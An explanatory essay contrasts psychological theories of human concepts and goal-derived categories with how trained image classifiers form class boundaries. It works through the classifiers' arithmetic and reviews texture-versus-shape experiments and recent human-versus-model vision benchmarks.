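# How human concepts differ from machine-learning class representations

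## Concepts, categories and classes

People sort things into kinds, and engineers build machine-learning systems that do something similar. The two ways of sorting can differ, even for a kitchen chair. Someone eating breakfast treats the chair as a seat, but the same person may stand on it to change a light bulb or, in a cold enough winter, might see it as firewood. An image classifier is a program trained to sort pictures into a fixed list of kinds. A standard classifier's only input is the pixels, so it gives a particular photograph of the chair the same label, "chair", whatever the person needs the chair for.

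The person standing on a chair to change the bulb would probably still call it "a chair" if asked. Naming a thing and using it are different tasks, and the classifier performs only the naming. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorization describes work on speakers of English, Spanish and Chinese, who apply words such as "jar" and "box" to different ranges of containers. Those differences in naming did not predict how the speakers sorted the same containers by similarity. A fair comparison between people and classifiers therefore has to account for which task the people were doing.

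### The basic terms

A percept is what someone perceives on one occasion, before or apart from any name for it, such as a brown, four-legged shape beside the table. A concept is the knowledge a person or system uses to treat different things as instances of one kind. A category is the set of things that someone treats as equivalent for some purpose. A cook's knowledge of chairs is a concept, and the chairs themselves make up the category. Medin and Rips (2005) write in *Concepts and Categories* that "concepts refer, and what they refer to are categories."

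A feature is a property of a thing that affects how someone categorizes it. The height of the chair matters to the person with the light bulb, and the dryness of its wood to the person with the stove. The word has a second use in machine learning, where a "learned feature" is a pattern in a network's activations, the numbers the network computes on the way from input to output.

A class is one of a classifier's possible outputs. Developers choose the classes before training by drawing up a list of names, called the label set. A label is the name from this list that someone has attached to a training picture, and it serves as the correct answer during training. In the usual design, a final step called softmax turns the network's scores into one probability per class, and the program reports the class with the highest probability.

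The word "concept" has a narrower and a broader sense. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on concepts uses it narrowly, for a mental representation that refers to things of some kind, and calls the body of information a thinker has about those things a "conception". Someone planning to hunt birds and someone planning to keep them as pets draw on different conceptions, but they may share one concept of a bird in this narrow sense. In the broader sense, which includes the information, their concepts differ. Some of the disagreement over whether human concepts change from one occasion to the next is about what the word means.

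### Four accounts of human concepts

The classical account treats a concept as a definition, a set of conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for membership. The stock example is "bachelor", defined as an unmarried man. The account goes back to Plato and Aristotle and did not arise from experiments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) explains that it is appealing because it accounts for learning, categorization and reference with one structure. People learn a concept by assembling its conditions and categorize things by checking them, and the concept refers to whatever meets them. Psychologists of the 1950s built this idea into their experiments, asking people to discover a rule such as "all red triangles" and recording how fast they found it. People can learn such rules, but McCloskey and Glucksberg's *Natural categories* (1978) provides some evidence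 that everyday concepts may not contain them. Thirty students judged 540 pairs of an item and a category in two separate sessions. They agreed that a chair is furniture and a cucumber is not, but they disagreed with one another about bookends, and often changed their own answers between sessions.

The prototype account replaces the definition with a set of properties that members typically have, and a thing belongs if it has enough of them. The motivating evidence came from Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*. They gave 400 students a minute and a half per item to list the attributes of ordinary things, 120 in all, twenty from each of six categories such as furniture, fruit and weapons. They then scored each item by how widely its category shared its attributes. For an item with k attributes the score was

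F = n₁ + n₂ + … + nₖ

where nⱼ is the number of the category's twenty items that have the j-th attribute. An attribute common to all twenty adds 20 to the score, and one peculiar to the item adds 1. In four of the six categories a single attribute held of every member, and in the other two none did. Even the attribute common to all the fruit, "you eat it", is true of a great deal that is not fruit. The scores correlated strongly with how good an example of the category other people had judged each item to be. Among the furniture, chair came first and telephone last. Rosch and Mervis were careful to call this a description of how categories are structured, and they offered no model of what goes on in the head.

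Exemplar theorists accepted the typicality findings but disputed that people store a summary of each category. Posner and Keele had shown in 1968 that people who learned to classify distorted versions of a dot pattern could then classify the undistorted original, which they had never seen, better than they classified new distortions. This seemed to prove that people extract an average. On the exemplar account, people instead store the examples and compare each new thing with them. An unfamiliar heron counts as a bird because it resembles remembered flamingos and storks. Medin and Schaffer tested the two accounts in 1978 with artificial categories in which an item could have many typical features or closely resemble one training example. Close resemblance influenced people's choices more. Medin and Rips add a later finding that people notice correlations within a category, for instance that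 small birds are more likely to sing than large ones. A single prototype cannot capture these correlations.

None of this explains why people sometimes give appearance so little weight when they categorize things. The psychologist Frank Keil asked children about an animal that was born a skunk but came to look and behave like a cat, and the children reliably said it was still a skunk. Such findings motivated the theory-based account, often called the "theory theory", which holds that a concept is embedded in beliefs about causes. On this account, wings matter to being a bird because they enable flight, and a skunk's stripes are only an effect of something inside it that makes it a skunk. One objection is that if a concept depends on a whole web of beliefs, two people with different beliefs may not share the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this objection as unresolved.

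Most researchers now accept that prototypes, exemplars and causal theories all play a part in human concepts, and that a person may use different ones on different occasions, even for the same subject matter. The philosopher Edouard Machery has concluded that psychology should drop the word "concept" and study the separate structures. Even if psychology keeps the word, "human concepts" covers several kinds of structure, which makes comparison with machines difficult. A system might match people's judgments of typicality but fail completely on judgments about causes.

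### A four-row contrast

*Human-AI Common Ground for Training and Operations* (Lynn, Latiff and colleagues, 2024), a paper presented at a conference on military training and simulation, has a table that gives the most compact statement of how human concepts are supposed to differ from those of AI systems. Spencer Lynn, Susan Latiff, William Norsworthy and Peter Weyhrauch work at Charles River Analytics, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Their co-author Mark Turner, a cognitive scientist at Case Western Reserve University, has written on conceptual blending since the 1990s. The US Air Force funded the work. The table is paraphrased below.

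| | Human concepts | AI concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Make sense of what someone perceives, given that person's goals | Classify the input as if the classes were objectively valid |
| Construction | Blended: people build them in real time, within limits that current goals set | Static: a class has a predefined collection of features, exclusive to it |
| Context | Situated: context shapes the building and can become part of the concept | Situated: context serves to condition the classification |
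| Fit to the percept | Degenerate: several concepts may validly explain one percept | Non-degenerate: one concept to one percept, with exceptions treated as noise |

Blending means combining parts of existing concepts into a new one that makes sense of the current case. Lynn and colleagues illustrate it with the sentence "The greeble is on the table." A reader who has never seen the word "greeble" can use what they know about tables, and about one thing being on another, to infer that a greeble is probably a physical object, small and light enough for a table to hold. *Growing An Embodied Generative Cognitive Agent* (Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus, 2023), an earlier paper by an overlapping team, applies blending to the light bulb example. The person combines what a stepstool is good for with what they can see of the chair to form a new category, chair-as-stepstool. The paper describes this in terms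 of affordances, which are what an object allows a particular agent to do.

A situated concept is one whose content depends on the circumstances in which it is used. The distance that counts as near in "the greeble is near the cup" depends on the sizes of the cup, table and greeble, and is much shorter than the distance that counts as near for two aircraft. Concepts are degenerate when two or more different ones can each explain the same percept well. The term comes from biology, where it describes different components that can perform the same function. If three aircraft fly in a staggered line, for example, one observer may describe the middle one as between the others and another may describe it as beside them, and neither is mistaken.

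The table presents a thesis. Lynn and colleagues did not compare people with classifiers on any of its four rows. They evaluated only a prototype of their own system, and the rows list exactly the properties that system is meant to supply. The thesis may still be right, but the evidence for each row has to come from elsewhere, and some rows look more secure than others from the start.

The context row shows the weakest contrast because both entries use the word "situated". They differ in how much context can do, since it can become part of a human concept but can only influence an AI system's choice among existing classes. This is a difference of degree until someone specifies how to measure it.

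The construction row combines two claims. The first, that developers settle the classes before training, is true of a standard classifier. The second, that each class has its own predefined and exclusive features, fits the classical account of concepts, or a handwritten database of definitions, much better than it fits a neural network. A neural network learns its features during training, and one feature can count towards many classes.

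The theory behind the table makes a stronger claim about function than the table needs. Lynn, Loyall and Niehaus hold that categories do not exist without reference to some goal, and the 2024 paper calls it a fallacy to think that an object has an objective, intrinsic definition. Even if that is right as philosophy, it does not follow that people think this way. The children Keil studied treated being a skunk as a fact about the animal that a change of looks could not alter. Medin and Rips report something similar for whole systems of classification. Across Native American, other US and Lowland Maya groups, people's own groupings of local plants and animals correlated with scientific taxonomies at about 0.75 on average at the level of kinds such as elm or wolf, and usefulness did not appear to drive the groupings. If classifiers treat classes as objectively valid, so do people, at least for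 living things. The claim that categories depend on goals fits chairs better, because people make chairs for a purpose.

### The same complaint from other directions

Seven years earlier, Olier, Barakova and colleagues (2017) had made a related criticism in *Re-framing the characteristics of concepts and their relation to learning and cognition*, which reviewed the cognitive science of concepts with artificial agents in mind. They found support for the view that concepts are dynamic, flexible and dependent on context, and contrasted this with "many technical implementations assuming concepts as categories". In the chair example, the mistake is to confuse the set of chairs with the knowledge that lets someone pick chairs out and use them. The agreement between the two groups gives the criticism some support, but less than if they had started from different premises. Both rely on theories of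 embodied cognition, which tie thought closely to perception and action, so readers who doubt those theories will not see the two criticisms as independent.

Olier and colleagues also trained an architecture of deep generative models, networks that learn to produce data like the data they receive, and tested it on a navigation task without imposing any meanings on the data. The agent formed representations good enough to guide its behaviour in each situation. This is only one task, and the representations are far from human concepts, but the result suggests that the fault they had diagnosed lies in how engineers set up the problem, because a network that isn't trained to choose among labels need not have classes.

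Shani (2026) reaches a similar conclusion in *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts*, without the commitment to embodiment. Drawing on research on animals, people and AI, Shani lists thirteen operations that concepts support, but does not present the list as final. Categorization, which groups instances into classes, is listed separately from contextualization, in which a concept's meaning or range shifts with its surroundings. Composition, inference and revision in the light of new evidence are also separate operations. By that count, an image classifier is built for one of the thirteen operations, or two or three if drawing distinctions and extending to new instances are included. Shani also compares ten mathematical frameworks and judges that none supports all thirteen operations without additions. Vectors, the usual representation in neural networks, support categorization directly,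 while contextualization can be derived from the standard geometric structures.

Most of this argument concerns systems that choose from a list, and it is harder to apply to language models, which produce text. Lynn and colleagues grant that the output of these models is rich in blends, but attribute this to the human text they are trained on. In their view, the models neither blend representations of concepts nor use blends to understand or act. Other findings are hard to reconcile with calling language models "static". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites studies in which language models gave typicality ratings like those of people, generalized more readily from robins than from penguins, and interpreted unfamiliar combinations of words competently. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) reports that a model's internal representation of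 a concept changes with context, while the relations among the changed versions stay consistent. The paper covers only text models and leaves open whether vision models behave the same way.

Each row of the table therefore raises two questions. The first is whether the difference appears when people and machines are tested on comparable tasks. The second is whether a difference that does appear separates people from AI systems in general, or only from the classifier that labels a photograph of a kitchen chair using a fixed list of answers.

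## What a class is in a trained image classifier

An image classifier turns a photograph into a label through a fixed sequence of arithmetic steps. The class "chair" depends on this arithmetic and on the pictures used to train the classifier, since none of the steps uses a definition of a chair.

### From pixels to a label

The photograph enters the network as a long list of numbers, x, that record the colour at each point. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple nonlinear function. The last layer before the decision produces a shorter list, h(x), of the picture's learned features. In ResNet-50, which many of the experiments below use, this list has 2,048 entries.

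The network then computes a score for each class k:

zₖ = wₖ · h(x) + bₖ

Here wₖ is a list of weights, one for each learned feature, and bₖ is a constant for the class. The dot means that the network multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the products.

Suppose a tiny network has three classes and two learned features. One feature is high when the picture contains a raised flat surface, the other when it contains a backrest. Learned features in real networks are not always this easy to name. For the photograph of the kitchen chair, the surface feature is 2, the backrest feature is 1, and all the constants are zero.

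| Class | Weight on surface | Weight on backrest | Score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair | 1.5 | 1 | 4 | 0.72 |
| Stool | 2 | −1 | 3 | 0.27 |
| Ladder | 0.5 | −1 | 0 | 0.01 |

The last column comes from softmax, which raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

For scores of 4, 3 and 0, the exponentials are about 54.6, 20.1 and 1, which sum to about 75.7. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives the three probabilities, and the program reports "chair".

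These numbers don't change if the person holding the camera needs something to stand on, because the formulas don't include the person's goal.

*Category learning in deep neural networks* (Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal, 2025) shows that the standard training method does best when each output equals the probability of the class given the activity in the network. In a perfectly trained network, the 0.27 for "stool" would therefore mean that 27% of the pictures producing this activity carry the label "stool". It does not measure how useful the chair is as a step. The probabilities also have to sum to one, and the network has no output for "none of these", so it would divide the whole probability among chair, stool and ladder even for a picture of a cat.

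### How training draws the boundaries

Training needs a measure of how wrong an answer is, and the usual one is cross-entropy. The target is 1 for the correct class and 0 for every other class, and the loss is

L = −Σₖ tₖ ln pₖ = −ln p(correct class)

where tₖ is the target for class k. If the label on the photograph is "chair", the loss is −ln 0.72, or about 0.33. If the label is "stool", the loss is about 1.33. The program then adjusts all the weights in the network slightly to reduce the loss. The push on each score is proportional to tₖ − pₖ, so with the label "chair" it is +0.28 for chair, −0.27 for stool and −0.01 for ladder. Training lowers the stool score for this picture whether or not the chair would make a perfectly good stool, and it does the same to a second label that is also correct.

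After many such adjustments, the final step divides the space of learned features into regions, one per class. The boundary between chair and stool runs through the points where their scores are equal:

(w_chair − w_stool) · h + (b_chair − b_stool) = 0

In the example, the boundary is a straight line on which the backrest feature is a quarter of the surface feature. When the surface feature is 2, the boundary is at a backrest value of 0.5. The kitchen chair has a backrest value of 1, which is well above the boundary, on the chair side. If a coat over the back reduced that value to 0.3, the scores would be 3.3 for chair and 3.7 for stool, and the label would change to stool.

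The boundaries are flat however many learned features there are. Each region is also convex, so a straight line between any two points in the chair region stays inside it. Both properties hold only in the space of learned features. The earlier layers are nonlinear, so the same boundary can be extremely irregular in pixel space.

The label set, the weights, and the training objective are fixed by the time someone uses a standard classifier. Developers do not choose the features or draw the class boundaries by hand, because the classifier learns both during training. Its outputs are also graded, so a clear photograph of a chair might score 0.99 and an odd one 0.55, although both get the same label.

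Users can also regroup the classes without changing the network. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) did this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. ImageNet is a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, but they needed sixteen everyday kinds, so they added up the probabilities of the classes in each kind. A developer interested in seats could likewise add the chair's 0.72 to the stool's 0.27 and get 0.99. The developer's goal then influences the answer, but only because a person outside the network chose the grouping.

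### Why a class is not a list of defining features

Lynn and colleagues' table describes an AI class as a predefined collection of features that belongs to that class alone. Some AI systems work roughly like this. *What Machine Learning Tells Us About the Mathematical Structure of Concepts* (Otsuka, 2024) traces the idea to the expert systems of early AI, which applied rules to knowledge that specialists had supplied. A medical system might store the fact that blood vessels consist of veins, capillaries and arteries, and subdivide each by size and location. Someone had to decide which attributes mattered and which objects had them. Getting this knowledge out of experts was so difficult that the problem became known as Feigenbaum's bottleneck.

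Modern object recognition represents each picture as a point in a space of many dimensions. Otsuka groups this approach with the prototype and exemplar accounts of human concepts because all three rely on similarity. The toy network classifies by weighing features rather than checking a list of defining ones. The surface feature counts towards all three classes, and the backrest feature counts towards one class and against the other two. The label "chair" doesn't require a fixed amount of backrest. With a backrest value of 0.3, the network outputs "stool" when the surface feature is 2 but "chair" when it is 1.

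The weights for a class also differ somewhat from a prototype. Rosch and Mervis's family resemblance score weights an attribute by how common it is within a category, whereas a classifier's weights have to separate the class from the other classes. If the developer removed "stool" from the label set and retrained the network, a backrest might count much less toward the class "chair", even though chairs themselves would be the same.

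Machine learning also has more than one kind of class. *Aligning Generalisation Between Humans and Machines* (Ilievski, Hammer and colleagues, 2024) lists several. Decision trees define a category by limits on the values of its attributes, which is close to the classical account. Other methods store a prototype or a set of examples, and generative models represent a category as a probability distribution from which they can draw new instances.

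### How labels reshape the representation

Training draws boundaries through a space and also changes the distances within it. Psychologists have long known of a similar effect in people, called categorical perception. People can more easily tell apart two stimuli on opposite sides of a category boundary than two on the same side, even when the physical difference is the same.

Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal explain why a network trained on labels should show this effect too. Imagine a series of pictures in which a chair gradually turns into a stool, and let x now stand for the position in the series. Let p(x) be the probability that the picture at x is a chair. The sensitivity of the class to a small step along the series is

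F_cat(x) = p′(x)² / [p(x)(1 − p(x))] = p(x)(1 − p(x)) · L′(x)²

where L(x) is the logarithm of the odds, ln[p/(1 − p)], and the dash marks a rate of change. If the log-odds change at a steady rate, only the product p(1 − p) matters. It is 0.25 at the boundary, where p is one half, and about 0.01 where p is 0.99. A small step at the boundary therefore has about 25 times as much bearing on the class as the same step deep inside chair territory.

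Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal define a second quantity, F_code(x), for how much the activity in the network changes with the same small step. For a network with a very wide last layer and little noise, they find that the information its activity R carries about the class Y is

I(Y, R) = I(Y, X) − ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] P(x) dx

where I(Y, X) is the information available in the position x itself and P(x) is how common each position is. Reducing cross-entropy means, among other things, making the subtracted term small. The cheapest way to do so is to make F_code large where F_cat is large. The network ends up spreading out the pictures near a boundary and squeezing together those well inside a class.

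The two researchers tested this on handwritten digits, using a network with two hidden layers of 256 units each, trained to recognize all ten digits. They made a series of 31 images that gradually turned a 4 into a 9 and measured the last hidden layer's sensitivity along the series, averaging over ten training runs. After training, sensitivity was greatest around the point where the network's answer switched from 4 to 9. According to the theory, when one class is more varied than the other, sensitivity peaks slightly on that class's side of the boundary, though usually very close to it.

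Classifiers resemble people in this respect. The theory assumes wide networks and full knowledge of the data, and digits are much simpler than kitchens, but in earlier experiments the researchers had found the same stretching in deeper networks and with pictures of cats and dogs.

The stretching also depends on which labels the developer chose. Training a network to tell chairs from stools encourages sensitivity to backrests, but not to whether a chair would bear an adult's weight. If a layer discards that information, no later layer can recover it. In practice, networks trained on labels keep much more information than the labels require, and engineers routinely reuse their learned features for other tasks. But the person changing the light bulb can't count on those features to show whether the chair would hold them.

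### Whatever separates the labels

Any pattern that helps predict the training labels can lower the cross-entropy loss. If every stool in the training set stood in a bar and every chair in a kitchen, a network could reduce its loss by learning to recognize bars. This is shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a pattern that works on the training pictures but is not the one its developers intended. A network that had learned this shortcut would label a chair photographed in a bar as a stool.

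Ilievski and colleagues write that statistical learners typically rely on correlations, whereas people also reason from causes. The children in Keil's study judged that the cat-like animal was still a skunk because they knew it had been born one. A classifier given a photograph of the altered animal could use only its appearance.

Networks can classify many ImageNet pictures correctly by using shortcuts. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) reports tests of convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. Some of these were BagNets, which can combine evidence from many small patches but cannot use the arrangement of the patches. With patches of only 9 by 9 pixels, a BagNet had the correct class among its top five answers for 70.0% of ImageNet pictures, compared with 92.9% for an ordinary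 ResNet-50. A patch that size is far too small to contain the outline of an object such as a chair, so a network can classify a large share of the benchmark correctly without recognizing outlines.

Whether a pattern counts as a shortcut depends on what the developer wanted. Burgert and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on everyday photographs, medical images and aerial images. Scrambling shapes did the most damage to the networks trained on everyday photographs. Removing colour hurt most of the medical networks badly, and smoothing out texture hurt the aerial ones. Many aerial classes, such as fields and residential areas, look like textures from above, so using texture to recognise them may be appropriate rather than a shortcut.

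### The texture experiments

The best-known evidence that classifiers and people use different cues comes from Geirhos and colleagues. They used style transfer, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to make 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by visual noise, and then chose among sixteen categories. The instructions were neutral between shape and texture. The team collected 48,560 responses from 97 people across nine experiments, and tested four networks trained on ImageNet with the same images.

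Most of the four networks classified a cat with elephant skin as an elephant. When people gave an answer that matched either the shape or the texture of an image, it matched the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% to 42.9% for the other three networks.

The team then repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly selected paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, and trained a new ResNet-50 on the result. The share of shape choices rose to 81%. The architecture and the label set had not changed, so neither can explain the original preference for texture. Two networks can therefore assign the same label, "cat", based on quite different properties of a picture.

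Later work has weakened the conclusion that convolutional networks are inherently biased towards texture. Burgert and colleagues point out that the "texture" in these images included colour and bits of shape, and that it covered both the object and the background, which gave it an advantage with networks that add up evidence from the whole picture. The response icons showed silhouettes, which may have made people more likely to choose by shape.

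*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adds objections to the scoring. A network that recognizes 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognizes 80% and 20%. The usual procedure also considers only a few of the network's classes. When convolutional networks could choose among all their classes, they identified the shape in just 4% of the conflict images and the texture in 21%. In a study with 88 participants, people agreed fairly well about the shapes in these images (0.73, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but poorly about the textures (0.29). The human preference for shape may partly reflect how hard the textures were to recognize.

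Burgert and colleagues replaced the conflict with a simpler test that removes one cue at a time and measures how much accuracy remains. They cut each picture into a 3-by-3 grid and shuffled the pieces to disrupt the overall shape. A 6-by-6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of a handle. Twenty people took part, and this time they chose from written names. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the intact pictures. CLIP is a model trained on pictures paired with text.

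| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture smoothed | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| CLIP | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The older network depended far more on local shape than on texture. Modern training closed much of the gap with people, and CLIP nearly eliminated it. These results are limited because the researchers mostly selected pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified with high confidence, and because some modern training methods involve alterations that resemble the shuffling. Both lines of work found that early ImageNet networks relied on small-scale detail much more than people do, and that different training reduced this reliance. They disagree about whether to call that detail texture or local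 shape.

### How far current models still differ from people

*Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that standard vision networks still mostly follow texture on a new set of conflict images, and that adding language to the training shifts them towards shape. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) finds that traditional convolutional networks lean towards texture, while generative models lean much more towards shape. Its results vary greatly from one object to another, which an average can hide. Both papers use conflict images, so at least some of the objections to the original experiment apply to them.

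Comparing the mistakes of people and models avoids having to decide what counts as texture. In *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), Xu, Dickens and colleagues used an existing set of human responses to pictures with distortions such as blur, noise and low contrast. They grouped the distortions by how hard they made the task for people, then measured whether people and models failed on the same pictures and whether they gave the same wrong answers. The models were usually more accurate than people on clear pictures. Models that combine vision and language made the most human-like errors overall on distorted pictures. Convolutional networks did comparatively well under mild distortion, but under severe distortion their agreement with people fell to almost nothing in some conditions.

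No model's mistakes came close to matching people's mistakes as well as people's matched one another's. This is stronger evidence of a remaining difference than the texture scores, because it does not depend on a choice between two artificial cues. However, the models tested, such as ResNet, CLIP and BLIP, are well behind the best systems of late 2026.

Tests of those newer systems use questions and free-form answers, so they measure visual ability more broadly than a classifier's choice of label. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, more than half of them with images. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, before the researchers added variants. The models did less well on a test of consistency, which grouped the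 questions into sets of four close variants and required four correct answers to each variant. The top five models met that standard for an average of 85.8% of the sets. Visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less there than on text.

*HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. The researchers tested eight models on 2,876 visual questions that three people had each answered correctly. GPT-6 Astra did best, solving 65.6% within three tries. It solved 83.4% of the questions about fine visual distinctions but only 27.5% of the counting questions, and no other model counted better. The scores are low partly because the researchers removed questions that models could already answer reliably. Still, the failures include ordinary tasks, such as working out how many eggs fit in three trays.

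## How goals shape human categories

In the vision tests described so far, people and models reported what a picture showed and did not need the pictured objects for anything. Outside the laboratory, people usually sort things for a purpose, and that purpose can change how they sort them. A category is goal-dependent if its members or its best examples change with what the categorizer wants to do. "Things to stand on" is clearly goal-dependent, but it is less clear whether "chair" or "bird" is.

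Writers on the subject make two easily confused claims. The weak claim is that goals change which features count when people categorize something. In *Concepts and goals*, an online note to a book about emotion, the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett gives the example of an apple. Someone who wants to eat it might describe it as round, red and crunchy, while someone who wants to plant a tree might mention the seeds. The strong claim is that no category exists without a goal. A related idea goes back to Ludwig Wittgenstein. According to the interpretation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on categorization, he held that people who use a category such as games impose on it a definition that suits certain goals.

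A few good examples are enough to show that goals shape some human categories, but they can't show that goals shape all of them, because a single category that stays the same whatever people want would disprove that.

### Categories made for the occasion

Most research on concepts before the 1980s used familiar categories such as birds and furniture. Barsalou (1983), in *Ad hoc categories*, studied categories that people put together for an immediate goal, such as things to take from a burning house. Members of ordinary categories share properties that tend to occur together, such as feathers, flying and building nests, but members of an ad hoc category do not. A child, a dog, a stereo and a blanket may all be worth saving from a fire, but the dog has much more in common with a fox than with the stereo. Most people rarely think of such a category until they need it.

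Barsalou tested whether people treat these collections as real categories, with better and worse members, or just as lists. Twelve students read short stories that each gave a character a goal. In one, a man named Roy had double-crossed the Mafia and had to leave Las Vegas. The students then marked which of six options were ways to escape being killed by the Mafia, and ranked all six from best example to worst. Across eight such categories, agreement between the students' rankings averaged 0.87 on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). The students also disagreed about whether some items belonged, as people do about whether bookends are furniture.

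Later experiments in the same paper compared ad hoc categories with common ones.

| | Common categories | Ad hoc categories |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in rating typical members (0 to 1) | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Different examples named, in 80 answers per category | 20 | 37 |
| Words recalled from a studied list | 58% | 42% |
| Ease of naming the category, no goal given (1 to 7) | 6.9 | 4.3 |
| Ease of naming the category, goal given (1 to 7) | 6.8 | 6.3 |

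People agreed about as well on the best examples of ad hoc categories, such as "things that can float", as on the best examples of common categories, such as fruit. The big differences were in memory. When twenty students wrote down the first four examples they thought of for each category, their answers varied much more for ad hoc categories than for common ones. In the recall test, 36 students studied 48 words in twelve groups of four. Students whose groups formed ad hoc categories remembered at least one word from an average of 7.3 groups, the same as students whose groups were random words. Those whose groups formed common categories averaged 9.4. Ad hoc categories such as "plunder taken by conquerors" were apparently no easier to find in memory than groups of unrelated words.

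The last two rows of the table are the most relevant to goals. Twenty-four students tried to name a category for each of several sets of four items. One set was getting involved in local politics, getting rich, having a garage sale and going to school. Half the students read a story before each set. For this one, the story was about a man who had moved to California and had no friends. Without the stories, twelve students' labels for an ad hoc set named nearly six different categories on average. With the stories, they named slightly more than two. For fruit, birds and sports, every student found a label with or without a story, and the stories didn't make the task easier.

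The participants were small groups of students working with words on paper, and none faced a real house fire. Still, the contrast is large, and it fits Barsalou's observation that it would be very distracting if every chair brought to mind "emergency firewood" and "used to prop doors open". On his account, people first recognize the object as a chair, then classify it again if a goal requires it. That supports the weak claim but is hard to square with the strong one, because the first classification doesn't seem to need any particular goal.

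A category can also stop being ad hoc through repeated use. Someone who often goes camping, for example, no longer has to work out what to take. Barsalou describes an unpublished experiment in which people used a set of ad hoc categories repeatedly for a week. People can usually estimate very well how many members of a common category they have just seen in a list. The participants had no sense of this for the ad hoc categories before the week of practice, but afterwards they did equally well with both kinds. Barsalou later introduced the term "goal-derived" for all categories, new or well practised, that serve a goal and cut across ordinary kinds.

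### Why the best diet food is not an average one

Rosch and Mervis found that the most typical piece of furniture is the one that has the most in common with other furniture. Typicality works differently in goal-derived categories. Barsalou's *Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* (1985) compared several possible sources of typicality, including central tendency (a member's average similarity to the other members) and closeness to an ideal (the feature a member should have to best serve the goal).

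The ideal diet food has zero calories. If the options are celery with 10 calories, an apple with 95 and a pot of yoghurt with 150, the apple is closest to the average of 85, but the celery is a better example of a diet food because it is closest to zero. An ideal can matter even if hardly any member of the category reaches it, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on ad hoc categories. In the 1985 experiments, similarity to other members predicted typicality only for common categories, while closeness to the ideal predicted it for both common and goal-derived ones. For example, people considered nutritious vegetables better examples of vegetables, which are a common category.

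*Ideals, central tendency, and frequency of instantiation as determinants of graded structure* showed in a second experiment that both factors cause a thing to seem typical, rather than only correlating with typicality, and that what makes something typical of a given category can change with the context. These results make it hard to divide categories simply into goal-driven and goal-free ones. Goals also affect which vegetables seem most typical, although vegetables have a good deal in common apart from being good for people.

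The encyclopedia's entry summarizes Barsalou's 1991 account of how people might build a goal-derived category. Someone planning a holiday starts with a frame, a mental outline of a trip with gaps for the destination, the transport and the luggage. They then add constraints and preferences to each gap. A person living in Glasgow might require a destination they can reach by train, and prefer a journey with as few stops as possible. Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris fit this description, but little else distinguishes them from other cities. The preference for few stops acts as an ideal, so it determines which of the four is the best example.

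The account explains how people can have a category before they have met its members, whereas a child presumably needs to see some birds before forming a category of birds. It also identifies some unexpected goal-derived categories, such as food, buyers and merchandise. Food, for example, includes certain plants, animals and manufactured things because people can eat them. These categories matter so much to people that they have ordinary one-word names. A developer who puts "food" in a label set has therefore included a goal-derived category, possibly without noticing, and its membership depends on the goal that the people labelling the pictures had in mind.

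### Trees, birds and breakfast foods

Trees are a harder test of whether goals shape categories than diets or holidays are, because trees grow regardless of human purposes and look much the same to everyone. In *Tall is typical*, Lynch, Coley and Medin (2000) asked 24 tree experts from the Chicago area and 20 students to rate 48 species on how good an example of a tree each was. The experts were five taxonomists, who worked mainly in research and education, nine landscapers and ten people who maintained trees in parks.

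In a study published in 1997, the same experts had sorted cards with the names of the 48 trees. Landscapers made the most groups based on use, such as street trees, shade trees and ornamental trees. Maintenance workers' groups of this kind were mainly weed trees, which grow fast, have weak wood and need a lot of work. Taxonomists made none, and their sortings correlated at 0.97 with scientific classification. Most of the groups across all the experts were still botanical. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they asked for trees that "go together by nature".

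Goals had more influence on the ratings than on the sorting. Lynch and colleagues calculated how strongly each factor correlated with the ratings after controlling for the others. Across all the experts, the correlation was 0.54 for height and −0.59 for weediness, so experts tended to rate tall trees as good examples and weedy trees as bad ones. Similarity to other trees had a weaker effect. Among the maintenance workers, weediness was the main factor and height had no reliable effect. Landscapers and taxonomists relied on both height and weediness.

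The students based their rankings almost entirely on familiarity. Few of them had heard of the Amur maple, but they ranked it first, probably because they knew other maples and assumed it was similar. The experts ranked this small tree 46th out of 48.

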